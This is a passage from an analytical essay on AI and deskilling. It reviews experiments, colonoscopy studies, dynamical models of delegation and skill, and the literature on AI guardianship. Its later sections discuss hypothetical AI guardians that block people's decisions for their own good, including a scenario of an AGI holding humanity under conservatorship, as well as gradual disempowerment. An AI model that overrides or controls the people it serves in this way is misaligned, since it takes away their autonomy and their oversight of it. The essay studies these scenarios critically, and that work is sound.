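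Pupils first worked on practice problems in three groups. One group had only their notes and textbook. The second could also use GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but included advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Pupils did better work while they had AI. Once it was taken away, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. If the textbook group averaged 60 marks, for example, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

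GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm. This comparison is much stronger evidence for hints than the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its use of teachers' advice, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Hints make pupils do more of the work themselves, while the teachers' advice may have prevented wrong or confusing explanations.

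As with the programmers, this is mostly evidence that the pupils failed to learn. They had seen the material before, but pupils usually learn to use a half-understood method by practising it in review sessions. Someone who copies the answers misses that practice. Young adults who go straight from school into guardianship face a similar risk.

Some experiments find neither a loss nor a lasting gain. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton". It helped consultants with no technical training do data science, but the improvement did not persist when they lost access. A consultant who returns to her original level has not lost any skill of her own. Her manager could easily mistake the change for a decline in her skill, particularly if he never saw her work without AI before.

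### Colonoscopy in Poland

To find out whether AI can erode an established skill, researchers need to study people who had that skill before they used AI. The best-known such study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It included 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. During a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen.

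Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas or cancers in about 39 more of the later patients.

The six-point fall comes from comparing the periods before and after the AI arrived, and nobody randomised patients between them. The study is easy to mistake for a randomised trial because the four centres were taking part in one, and after the AI arrived, the date of an examination decided whether the system was switched on. All four centres had AI in early 2022, so the study can't show whether the fall would have happened anyway. It also only partly tests the effect of withdrawing AI, since the doctors were still using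 it on other days.

Other things also changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres with more room for patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. The later patients were slightly younger, more of them were men, and more had sedation. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. But they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. If people from the waiting list had less urgent problems, they may have had fewer adenomas.

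Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, also thinks that unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain. In her commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, she points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. If these patients had been similar to the earlier ones and the AI had helped, the rate should have been above 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may look good in trials partly because the trials compare it with doctors it has made worse. That is possible, but only if the doctors declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI.

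The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones because luck played some part in them. This may explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it doesn't easily explain why the average fell, since doctors with unusually poor results should have improved.

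If the doctors really did miss more adenomas, they are more likely to have been paying less attention than to have lost skill. Three months of part-time AI use is unlikely to have destroyed an ability that took decades to build, particularly as they were still doing hundreds of examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They also cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. Missing an adenoma through inattention is just as bad for the patient, but attention should recover much faster than skill. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the word "deskilling" in the paper's title.

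### Doctors who showed no loss

A Norwegian team has since tried a design closer to a withdrawal test. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The team measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. One member of the team, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study.

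| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. More than half of the gain in the inexperienced doctors' average remained, mostly because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. The remaining gain nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

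This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is uncertain enough to allow a true fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' last patients were older than their first, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so polyps were probably more common among the last patients. The comparison did not adjust for this difference, which could hide a small loss.

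The trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it could miss skill that doctors never acquired, though it can detect a large loss of skill. The lack of a comparison group may not matter much for the experienced doctors. But the inexperienced doctors did their last examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and trainees normally improve in that time. If similar trainees without AI would have improved by five points, then staying level would mean that AI had reduced these doctors' learning. If such trainees have usually stopped improving by then, they would be expected to stay level even without AI.

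Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A habit of relying on the AI might lower performance while doctors are still using it, then disappear after they stop. This would fit the idea that the Polish doctors were less attentive rather than less able. There may also have been no real effect in Poland, in which case the studies don't conflict.

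Two other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that their detection rates without it did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to learn faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a medical journal, called this result "a reassuring signal". But people can improve over three years for many reasons, and the doctors' growing experience could hide a harmful effect of the AI.

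In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained doctors later did better on their own. This suggests that AI can teach beginners where to look, but the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

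Colonoscopy is a favourable case for keeping skills in one respect, because the doctor still has to steer the camera, look at the spot the AI marks on the screen and decide what it is. A system that did the whole examination would leave the doctor much less to practise. Similarly, a nursing assistant who gives a spoken prompt leaves the resident more to do than one who does up every button.

### Essays and brain activity

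In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical activity of people's brains while they wrote essays like those in the SAT, an American university admissions test. According to Zhou, those who used ChatGPT had the lowest "neural engagement". The study, whose title also refers to a build-up of "cognitive debt", got a lot of attention. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies limited by small samples.

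We would expect less brain activity in someone whose essay a chatbot is partly writing. A man on a bus uses his legs less than a man walking beside it, but that doesn't mean he has trouble walking. The recordings measure how much work people did with help, while evidence of a dependency spiral would have to show what they can do without it. Recordings of this kind also produce many numbers, for different parts of the scalp and different frequencies, so a small study has many chances to find differences that aren't real.

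Even weaker brain activity during a later essay written alone would be hard to interpret. The person might be trying less, but people also need less effort for tasks they have mastered. Examiners could better judge whether skill had declined by marking unaided essays from before the AI use and several months after it, without knowing who had used AI. If the later essays were just as good, the brain recordings would hardly matter.

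Experiments on what people write are more informative. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised experiments in which people who wrote with AI produced less varied ideas and more similar phrases, even when they later wrote without it. This may be habit rather than a loss of skill. Someone who has picked up phrases that chatbots often use might still be able to write in other ways if she had a reason to.

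### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Working with fractions and finding polyps are very different from the decisions guardians make, such as where somebody should live or whom she should see, but people ask chatbots about those decisions too. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations with AI models for signs of what they called disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could distort a person's beliefs about reality, value judgements, or actions.

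Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent). About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 76,000 of the severely distorting kind and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, than in those about technical subjects such as software.

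These figures count conversations that could be harmful, not people who became less capable. Rates of actual disempowerment were lower. A man who asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife and then does as it suggests has given up some control over an important decision, but he may be just as able to make the next one himself. He may also have been unable to decide for months before he asked, in which case his indecision led to the conversation.

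To study dependence, researchers would also need to follow the same people over time, rather than look at conversations separately, and see how they decide when they have nobody to ask. A thousand such conversations could come from 1,000 people, probably few of whom are becoming dependent, or from ten people who have 100 each and may all be becoming dependent.

### Whether losses build up over years

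Nobody has shown that using AI makes people steadily less capable over years. Most randomized experiments tested people within minutes or hours. Liu and colleagues mention an exception, Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates did worse after AI-assisted coursework and the deficit lasted. This suggests that what students fail to learn during a course may stay unlearned, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that people lose what they already know.

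In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Computer scientists have hardly studied deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to people's thinking or mental health, but none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and researchers often publish work on skills in medical or educational journals instead. Even so, long-term evidence of harm is lacking partly because there are few long-term studies.

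People who stop doing arithmetic get slower at it, and AI can take over many more tasks than a calculator can, so it is reasonable to expect some loss of skill eventually. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this wider range makes AI worse than earlier tools in this respect. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Writing, reasoning and judgement are broad skills, and people also need them to notice when an AI is wrong. The argument is sensible, but they present the loss as a risk and don't measure how much of these abilities anybody has lost.

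The argument also depends on the assumption that people stop practising. A doctor who uses AI for half of her examinations still does the other half alone, and a programmer who delegates routine code may spend more time on difficult design problems. If he gets worse at routine coding and better at design, a test of routine coding would measure only the loss. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often he must work without the AI and whether he can still tell when its code is wrong.

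*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question of how AI affects people's skills is likely to stay open for some time. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups over short periods. AI companies' records cover vast numbers of people, but they mostly show how people use the skills they already have. For example, a company can see that a user now asks for help with every email she writes, but not whether she could still write one herself.

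## Mathematical models of skill and reliance

Experiments can test one link of a dependency spiral at a time, but observing all four together over several years is much harder. Equations are an easier substitute. They can't show that anyone has lost a skill, but they can show whether the links would sustain each other, and under which assumptions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A ward's skill at a task, s, runs from 0 (she can't do it at all) to 1 (she does it perfectly). Each month she does the task alone raises s by 0.1(1 − s), so she improves fastest when she has the most to learn. Each month her guardian does it for her lowers s by 0.05s. The guardian tests her every month and takes over whenever s is below 0.6. Her skill starts at 0.55.

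| Months | Skill if left alone | Skill if guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.496 |
| 12 | 0.873 | 0.297 |

The protected person would pass the test after two months if left alone, but under guard she fails every review, by a wider margin each time. Although the guardian's tests are perfectly accurate, they only measure her competence while she is guarded.

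Small initial differences grow large. A ward who starts at 0.61 stays free and reaches 0.89 after a year, while one who starts at 0.59 falls to 0.32. A slightly inaccurate first test could reverse their outcomes.

The guardian would keep control even if the ward lost no skill during guarded months, because her skill would stay at 0.55 and she would fail every review.

Now suppose the guardian ignores the tests and takes over on a fixed fraction q of occasions. Her skill stops changing when the gains from practice equal the losses from being guarded:

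0.1(1 − q)(1 − s) = 0.05qs

Solving for s gives the level at which her skill settles:

s = (1 − q)/(1 − q + 0.5q)

This level stays at or above 0.6 as long as q is at most about 0.57, so the guardian could do more than half of the task and the ward would still pass. Her starting skill doesn't affect the long-run level. If the guardian stepped in half the time, even the ward who had fallen to 0.496 would be back above 0.6 in 13 months.

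### Fixed and adaptive delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a more general version of this problem. Their model describes someone who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to an AI. Two equations describe how the person's skill and reliance change together:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

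The symbols mean the following (Huang and Vishnoi write θ for s and θₐ for a):

- s is the person's skill, from 0 to 1.
- p is the fraction of tasks the person delegates, from 0 to 1.
- a is the AI's skill, on the same scale as s.
- Δ is the strength of the decay in skill when the person delegates, relative to the learning when they don't.
- κ is how quickly the person changes their reliance on the AI.
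- ds/dt and dp/dt are the rates at which s and p change over time.

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) is learning from the tasks the person does alone, and Δps is decay from the tasks they delegate. In the second, (1 − s)² is the person's average error and (1 − a)² is the AI's. People delegate more when the AI's average error is smaller than their own, and less when it is larger. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1 by slowing change near those limits. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors for mathematical convenience and don't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

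If p never changes, only the first equation matters, and skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). This is the formula from the worked example, where Δ was 0.5. Each fixed p therefore has one stable level of skill, meaning a level that a person returns to after a small disturbance. Heavy delegation leads to low skill, but someone who later delegates less will regain skill.

When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. The person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses all their skill. The outcome is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on where they start, even if the AI and the rates of learning and decay are the same.

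A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. The point on it where neither skill nor delegation changes is easy to calculate. Delegation stops changing when the person is as skilled as the AI, so s = a. Skill stops changing when learning equals decay, so p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa). For an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay of 2, this point is at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30 per cent of tasks will improve, overtake the AI and stop using it, while someone equally skilled who delegates 40 per cent will lose skill and rely on the AI more, which reduces their skill further.

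People who start out less skilled than the AI can also either become independent or lose their skill. Huang and Vishnoi set κ to 3 in most of their plots. At that value, someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 10 per cent of her tasks at first becomes more skilled than the AI before her reliance has grown much, and she ends up independent. If she delegates 30 per cent at first, her skill rises to about 0.43 and then falls towards zero. Anyone who assessed her during the rise would conclude that the AI was doing her no harm.

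Her results would look good for a while too. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse with it than they would alone, even if delegation improved their work at first. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. More AI assistance raises output at any level of skill, but it also changes how many people are at each level, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

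### Better AI and possible remedies

In this model, a better AI leads more people to end up with low skill, even though it does not make them forget faster. People reduce their reliance only once they outperform the AI, and they must learn more to outperform a better one. They also delegate more in the meantime, so they get less practice.

Raising the AI's skill to 0.8, with the same decay, moves the dividing point to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of one ninth. Because the curve never slopes downwards, someone with a skill of 0.5 can then delegate at most a ninth of their tasks without ending up at zero, compared with almost a third with the weaker AI. The better AI also takes longer to overtake, so its users can look better off for longer.

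Huang and Vishnoi propose three remedies. In the first, people cut their reliance more sharply whenever they do better than the AI. This makes more starting points lead to high skill, but the equations imply that it helps only people who started out better than the AI but delegated heavily. Those who start below the AI's level and are heading for low skill never outperform it, so they never get the evidence that would make them cut back.

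The second remedy adds a penalty for delegating, such as a deliberate inconvenience or the loss of a reward for practice. On the model's scale of errors, a penalty of 0.21 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 no more attractive than one with a skill of 0.5. In the third remedy, teachers mark down work they detect as AI-generated. Both should help beginners more than the first remedy, because they discourage delegation before people become good at the task.

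A more direct approach is to make people practise. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulates this with a similar pair of equations that also has two stable outcomes. When the AI's capability is 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without it raises their long-run capability from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, which is easy to misread as preserving 92 per cent of it. Even when people do two fifths of their tasks without the AI, their capability reaches only 0.53.

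### A model in which AI can raise ability

In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, delegating a task can only reduce skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to help or harm. It models fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. Each supports the other. Without AI, fluid intelligence settles at about 88 and crystallised intelligence at about 105 on an IQ-like scale. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues chose these values to resemble ordinary ageing between 20 and 60.

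AI can change how strongly each ability holds itself back and how much each supports the other. If it changes only one of these four influences, both abilities rise or fall together. But AI can also do both good and harm. For example, it might hold back people's reasoning but help them turn the reasoning they do into knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues measure each effect at the AI's full strength, as a proportion of the influence it changes. The table shows the results when the harm is 0.5.

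| Size of the benefit | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

Both abilities fall when the benefit is smaller than the harm, and both rise when the benefit is more than about 1.89 times the harm. In between, people know more but reason less well, so an examiner who tested only their knowledge would think that AI had helped them.

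The model can also produce a collapse, in which the stable state disappears, if AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough. But if AI changes nothing else, its full effect has to be at least 1.23 times the size of that contribution. This requires the strong assumption that reasoning reduces knowledge when AI's effect is at full strength. With other settings, a person's fluid intelligence swings between about 9 and 43 in a 31-year cycle. Jolakoski and colleagues present this only as something the equations allow, and they vary AI's effects freely instead of estimating them from data.

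The model is less useful for studying the dependency spiral, because nobody in it decides how much to delegate, and it has no equivalent of a guardian who responds to a decline with more help. But it does show that AI can change what people practise without making them less able. Whether they become more or less able depends on the sizes of effects that nobody has measured over the long term.

### Skill as a single number

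A ward may manage her money badly and her medicines well, but Huang and Vishnoi's main model gives her only one skill. They also simulate a version with two skills that decay at different rates, and still find two main outcomes. But that version has a single level of delegation, rather like a plenary guardianship order, so a person who hands over more of one kind of task also hands over more of the other. If delegation could differ between the two skills, as under a limited order, someone could plausibly lose one and keep the other.

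A version of Park and colleagues' model has two skills, so people can use the time they save on one to practise the other. If the AI is good at only one skill, and people spend all the time they save on the other, their average capability ends up slightly higher than without AI. If the AI is good at both, both skills collapse. The first case seems to describe a care home better, at least in principle, because a resident whom staff dress every morning could spend the time reading, though in practice she may just spend it waiting.

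### Decay under non-use

All of the two-outcome results above assume that people lose skill when they don't use it. That is reasonable in general, but how much they lose matters. In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, someone who delegates everything eventually loses all skill. Their general version allows a floor below which skill doesn't fall. With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay of 2, raising the floor from zero to 0.25 moves the dividing point from delegating a third of tasks to delegating half. A woman who has dressed herself for seventy years may have a much higher floor than a programmer who learned a new tool last week.

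These models also don't separate competence from performance. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a person who does worse alone has less skill. But the experiments with AI suggest that people may do worse partly because they give up sooner, and effort could return within days. Effort would need its own equation, with a much faster recovery, and people in such a model might not stay at the low outcome for long.

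Park and colleagues try to estimate the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single real result. Two of these results come from the Polish colonoscopy study and the Turkish school experiment, neither of which clearly measured forgetting. A single result also can't test the model, since some rate of forgetting will always fit it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence doesn't support their predictions of two outcomes and a sudden threshold, but they overstate how well it supports their rates of forgetting.

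Their most alarming claim is that the loss is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated a skill for a decade might need centuries to recover it. This claim rests on the assumption that people need existing skill to learn, which makes learning extremely slow when skill is near zero. The worked example assumes the opposite, so a ward with no skill would gain 0.1 in her first month. Both assumptions are simple, and they lead to completely different conclusions about recovery. People who left Pennhurst after an average of 24 years gained everyday skills within a few years, though most had not started from zero.

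### A helper that teaches

A helper who explains what she is doing may teach the person she helps. Huang and Vishnoi model this by letting delegated tasks pull people's skill towards the AI's skill, a, with strength β. Someone who delegates everything then ends up with a skill of βa/(β + Δ) instead of zero. For example, if β and Δ are both 2 and a is 0.5, the person's skill ends up at 0.25.

Huang and Vishnoi conclude that a low-skill outcome remains. The outcome is low in that the person never becomes as skilled as the AI, but the word can be misleading. With an AI skill of 0.95, a β of 8 and a decay of 2, someone who delegates everything settles at a skill of 0.76, and the guardian in the worked example would leave such a person alone. Whether it is harmful to rely on a good teacher therefore depends on how much skill the person needs, as well as whether the teacher has more.

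Designers can also try to increase how much people learn. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes an assistance system that accounts for its own effect on the user's learning, for activities where human skill is the goal, such as performance driving, surgical training and rehabilitation. In Huang and Vishnoi's terms, this would mean a higher β, though a good system might also leave the user more to do.

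### Choosing to delegate and being compelled

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the learner compares her own work with the AI's and decides how much to delegate, whereas a ward's guardian makes that decision for her. If a court order fixes how much control she keeps and nobody reviews it, the fixed version of the model describes her situation better. Her skill will fall to whatever level the order implies, but her decline won't cause her to lose more control, because a spiral requires a guardian or judge who responds to her performance.

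Such a guardian also has worse information than the learner. The learner always keeps a few tasks for herself, so she can notice when she has become better than the AI. A guardian who does everything sees none of the ward's unaided work and may judge her by reputation. Huang and Vishnoi find that when learners make the related error of overestimating the AI, more starting points lead to low skill. A guardian who underestimates the ward should have much the same effect.

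Models of employment come closer to compulsion. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how involved its workers stay in tasks that an AI can do. Workers learn most when the AI sometimes works and sometimes fails, because they can learn from its successes and practise when it fails. If skill is learned and eroded at equal rates, the equations imply that a worker must be about 67 per cent engaged to keep her skill when the AI fails half the time, and 91 per cent engaged when it fails one time in ten. Workers therefore need more deliberate involvement when the AI is more reliable, though in this model even complete disengagement never reduces their skill to zero.

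A firm may not want to pay for that involvement. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap", in which workers end up worse off over their lifetimes than they would have been without AI. This happens when whoever sets the policy plans less far ahead than the worker, or ignores what her skills are worth to her. Both conditions could easily apply to custody. A care assistant may plan only to the end of the shift, and the resident's ability to dress herself is worth more to her than to the home.

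### Data that could refute the models

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit their model to real people. For each period, researchers would need to know what share of tasks a person delegated, how well the person did without AI, and how well the AI did by itself. The tasks done without AI should be chosen at random, because people left to choose may keep the ones they find easy. Huang and Vishnoi demonstrate the method with invented data for a person whose delegation rises from 20 to 38 per cent while their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. In the fitted model, this person is on the low-skill side of the curve from the start. Because the data are invented, the example shows only that the calculation can be done, not that real people behave this way.

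They also say what would count against the model:

- The side of the curve on which people start doesn't predict their later skill.
- Early reliance makes no difference to later skill among people with the same initial skill.
- A more capable AI doesn't move the dividing curve as predicted.

The first two tests are fairly easy to pass. If people simply forget what they don't practise, heavy users will do worse later whether there are two stable outcomes or one.

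A sharper test would be to take AI away from randomly chosen heavy users for a few months and then give it back. If habit effectively fixes how much people delegate, these users should gradually return to their old level of skill. If Huang and Vishnoi are right, some should have improved enough to stay independent after the AI comes back. Park and colleagues also suggest looking at recovery. Models of simple decay predict that people will recover once the AI is gone, while their model predicts that people below a certain level will barely recover.

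The longest record anyone has fitted a model to is a poor test of either idea. Park and colleagues fitted their model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and it accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation. But average scores differ much more between countries than they change over time within a country, so a model can fit closely without explaining the changes well. Park and colleagues accept that the scores can't establish what caused the decline.

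The worked example suggests a way to study wards without withholding care at random. Where an assessment score decides how much help people get, those just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly identical at first. If custody reduces competence, their abilities should then diverge, as they did for the wards who started at 0.61 and 0.59. Researchers would have to test both groups later while they had no help. They would also need to check that assessors hadn't adjusted scores near the cut-off, which is easy to do for someone they are worried about.

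## Whether an AI guardian could create the need for itself

An AI guardian would restrict people or override their decisions for their own good because it rated them as less competent than itself or than their situation required. A program that blocked a woman's bank transfers because it had classed her as confused would be her guardian, at least over her money. A chatbot that writes her emails when she asks isn't one, since she can stop asking. Nobody has studied an AI with broad authority of this kind, so whether it would create the need for itself has to be argued from evidence about human guardians, people who use AI by choice, and much simpler machines.

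### Machines that already restrict people

Families and care homes use door alarms, GPS trackers and fall sensors to watch over people with dementia. Most of these devices only alert someone. If a man leaves the house at night and an alarm wakes his daughter, she decides whether to bring him back, so she is still the guardian.

Robert Howard and colleagues tested equipment of this sort in a British trial of 495 people with dementia, published in 2021. Some got a full package of assistive technology and telecare, and the others got only basic devices such as smoke detectors and pendant alarms. The full package did not significantly lengthen the time people stayed in their own homes. The trial mainly examined when people moved into care, so it provides little evidence on whether monitoring changed what they could do for themselves.

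Some wheelchairs override their users more directly. Care homes often keep people with dementia out of powered wheelchairs because they might hit someone, so Alex Mihailidis's group in Toronto developed chairs that stop before a collision. The override gives these people more freedom, since the alternative is no powered chair, and it could also give them more practice at steering.

Software can also restrict people who have no illness. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate whether a ChatGPT user was under 18, and that it would give the more restricted version to users whose age was uncertain. The system uses age as a proxy for competence. An adult whom it misjudges can remove the restrictions with a document that proves her age, but there is no comparable document to prove that someone can manage her own money.

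Research on these systems has mostly concerned safety, usability and accuracy. None of it seems to have included a withdrawal test.

### Predictions of decline

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) comes closest to describing a full AI guardian. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do a wide range of human tasks, and supposes that it sincerely serves humanity's interests. People hand it one decision after another because it decides better than they do, and institutions come to prefer its decisions to theirs. Eventually it holds all of humanity under a conservatorship, another American term for guardianship. People then lose skills such as critical thinking, and those who insist on deciding for themselves get worse results.

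In Krook's account, the AI takes over because it is better, and people's skills decline afterwards. The decline might make custody harder to leave, but custody would have begun without it. His evidence for the decline includes a survey of 319 people who used AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This could mean that trust makes people careless or that they sensibly check less when a task is easy.

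Krook also cites the case of the singer Britney Spears, who spent 13 years under a conservatorship while touring the world and performing complicated dances. Her case shows that protection can last a long time even when the protected person is obviously competent at something difficult, but not that protection made her less competent.

People's skills could also decline before any AI takes over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill that they expect AI to replace. Fewer people then learn it, which makes the AI more necessary. For example, a hospital that expects software to read its scans in ten years may stop training radiologists now. After ten years, it will have too few new radiologists to do without the software, even if the software is worse than expected.

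Kulveit and colleagues, writing about economies, cultures and states, think that states have educated their citizens partly because they needed capable workers and soldiers. The argument also applies to guardians. The staff in Kelman's nursing homes wanted patients to feed themselves because it saved work. An AI guardian with plenty of spare capacity would have no such reason to keep people capable.

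*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the phrase "dependency spiral" for a process in which people delegate one task after another to AI, each time for good reasons, and gradually lose the skills and confidence to manage without it. Grey and Segerie say that past some threshold the process sustains itself and becomes practically impossible to reverse, but they give no evidence that the threshold exists or of where it is. The process they describe also doesn't involve a guardian.

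Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies. Spears's case supports his view more than Krook's. Her fans campaigned for her release, she told a judge that she wanted her life back, and the conservatorship ended the same year.

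His objection gives a reason to think a steady decline into helplessness is less likely, but resisting a guardian takes confidence, organisation and some idea of what one has lost, and long custody could reduce all three. Spears was also rich, famous and able to speak for herself in court, unlike most wards.

### A simulation of narrowing choices

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI could reduce people's control over their lives even if it honestly tried to do what they wanted. Its advice can change what they want, and it could satisfy them by making their wishes simpler. The paper adds that people may not notice the loss, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

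In their simulations, a person repeatedly chooses among four actions. One always pays 1 point. The others pay 4, 10 and 100 points but succeed only 25, 10 and 1 per cent of the time, so all four pay 1 point on average. An AI that only watches 10,000 of the person's choices still rates some actions above others. It ranks the 10-point action best 31 per cent of the time, and the 100-point action only 18 per cent, because it gives extra weight to recent results and a lucky run changes its ratings. If it weighted all results equally, its ratings would gradually converge.

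In the main simulation, random events raise or lower the value of each of a person's four possible actions. Without an AI, she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the action it predicts she will value most, and raises that action's value by only 0.5 per cent of the size of the random changes. She ends up choosing a single action nearly all the time.

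Such a small nudge can have a large effect because random pushes mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. For example, 10,000 pushes of one unit, each equally likely to go up or down, typically move a value about 100 units from where it started. The same number of nudges of 0.005 units moves it 50 units. After a million steps, the random pushes would typically move it about 1,000 units and the nudges 5,000.

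But nothing in the simulation counteracts the AI's nudges. Most people get bored of doing the same thing, and even slight boredom would cancel nudges this small. Mitelut and colleagues also found that all four actions stayed in use if they limited how far the AI could move any value, a result they describe as trivial.

The model doesn't include skills, so the simulated person can't lose any. At the end she can still take all four actions, and she earns more reward than she did without the AI. Similarly, a man who always eats at the restaurant his phone recommends may still know how to find another one. The simulation suggests how an AI might narrow what people practise, but not that it would make them less competent.

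As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to score the effect of every action on a person's future goals, separately from its other benefits. A simplified form of their score, for one person, is:

K = Σ Uᵢ f(gᵢ)

Here f(gᵢ) is the value of goal i after the action, which depends on how much the goal would contribute to the person's well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Uᵢ is 1 if the goal has not lost value and a penalty factor if it has. Suppose a woman has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 9 and cut the other to 2. The action would look good under a plain sum, which rises from 10 to 11. With a penalty factor of 0.2, the score is 9 + 0.4 = 9.4, which is lower than the 10 she would have without the action.

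The penalty protects people from losing one part of their lives for the sake of another. But the formula doesn't require the woman to be able to reach her goals without the AI. If the AI drives her everywhere, her goal of visiting her sister keeps its full value even though she can no longer drive or read a bus timetable. A guardian could therefore get a high score while its ward became less and less competent.

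### From delegation to control

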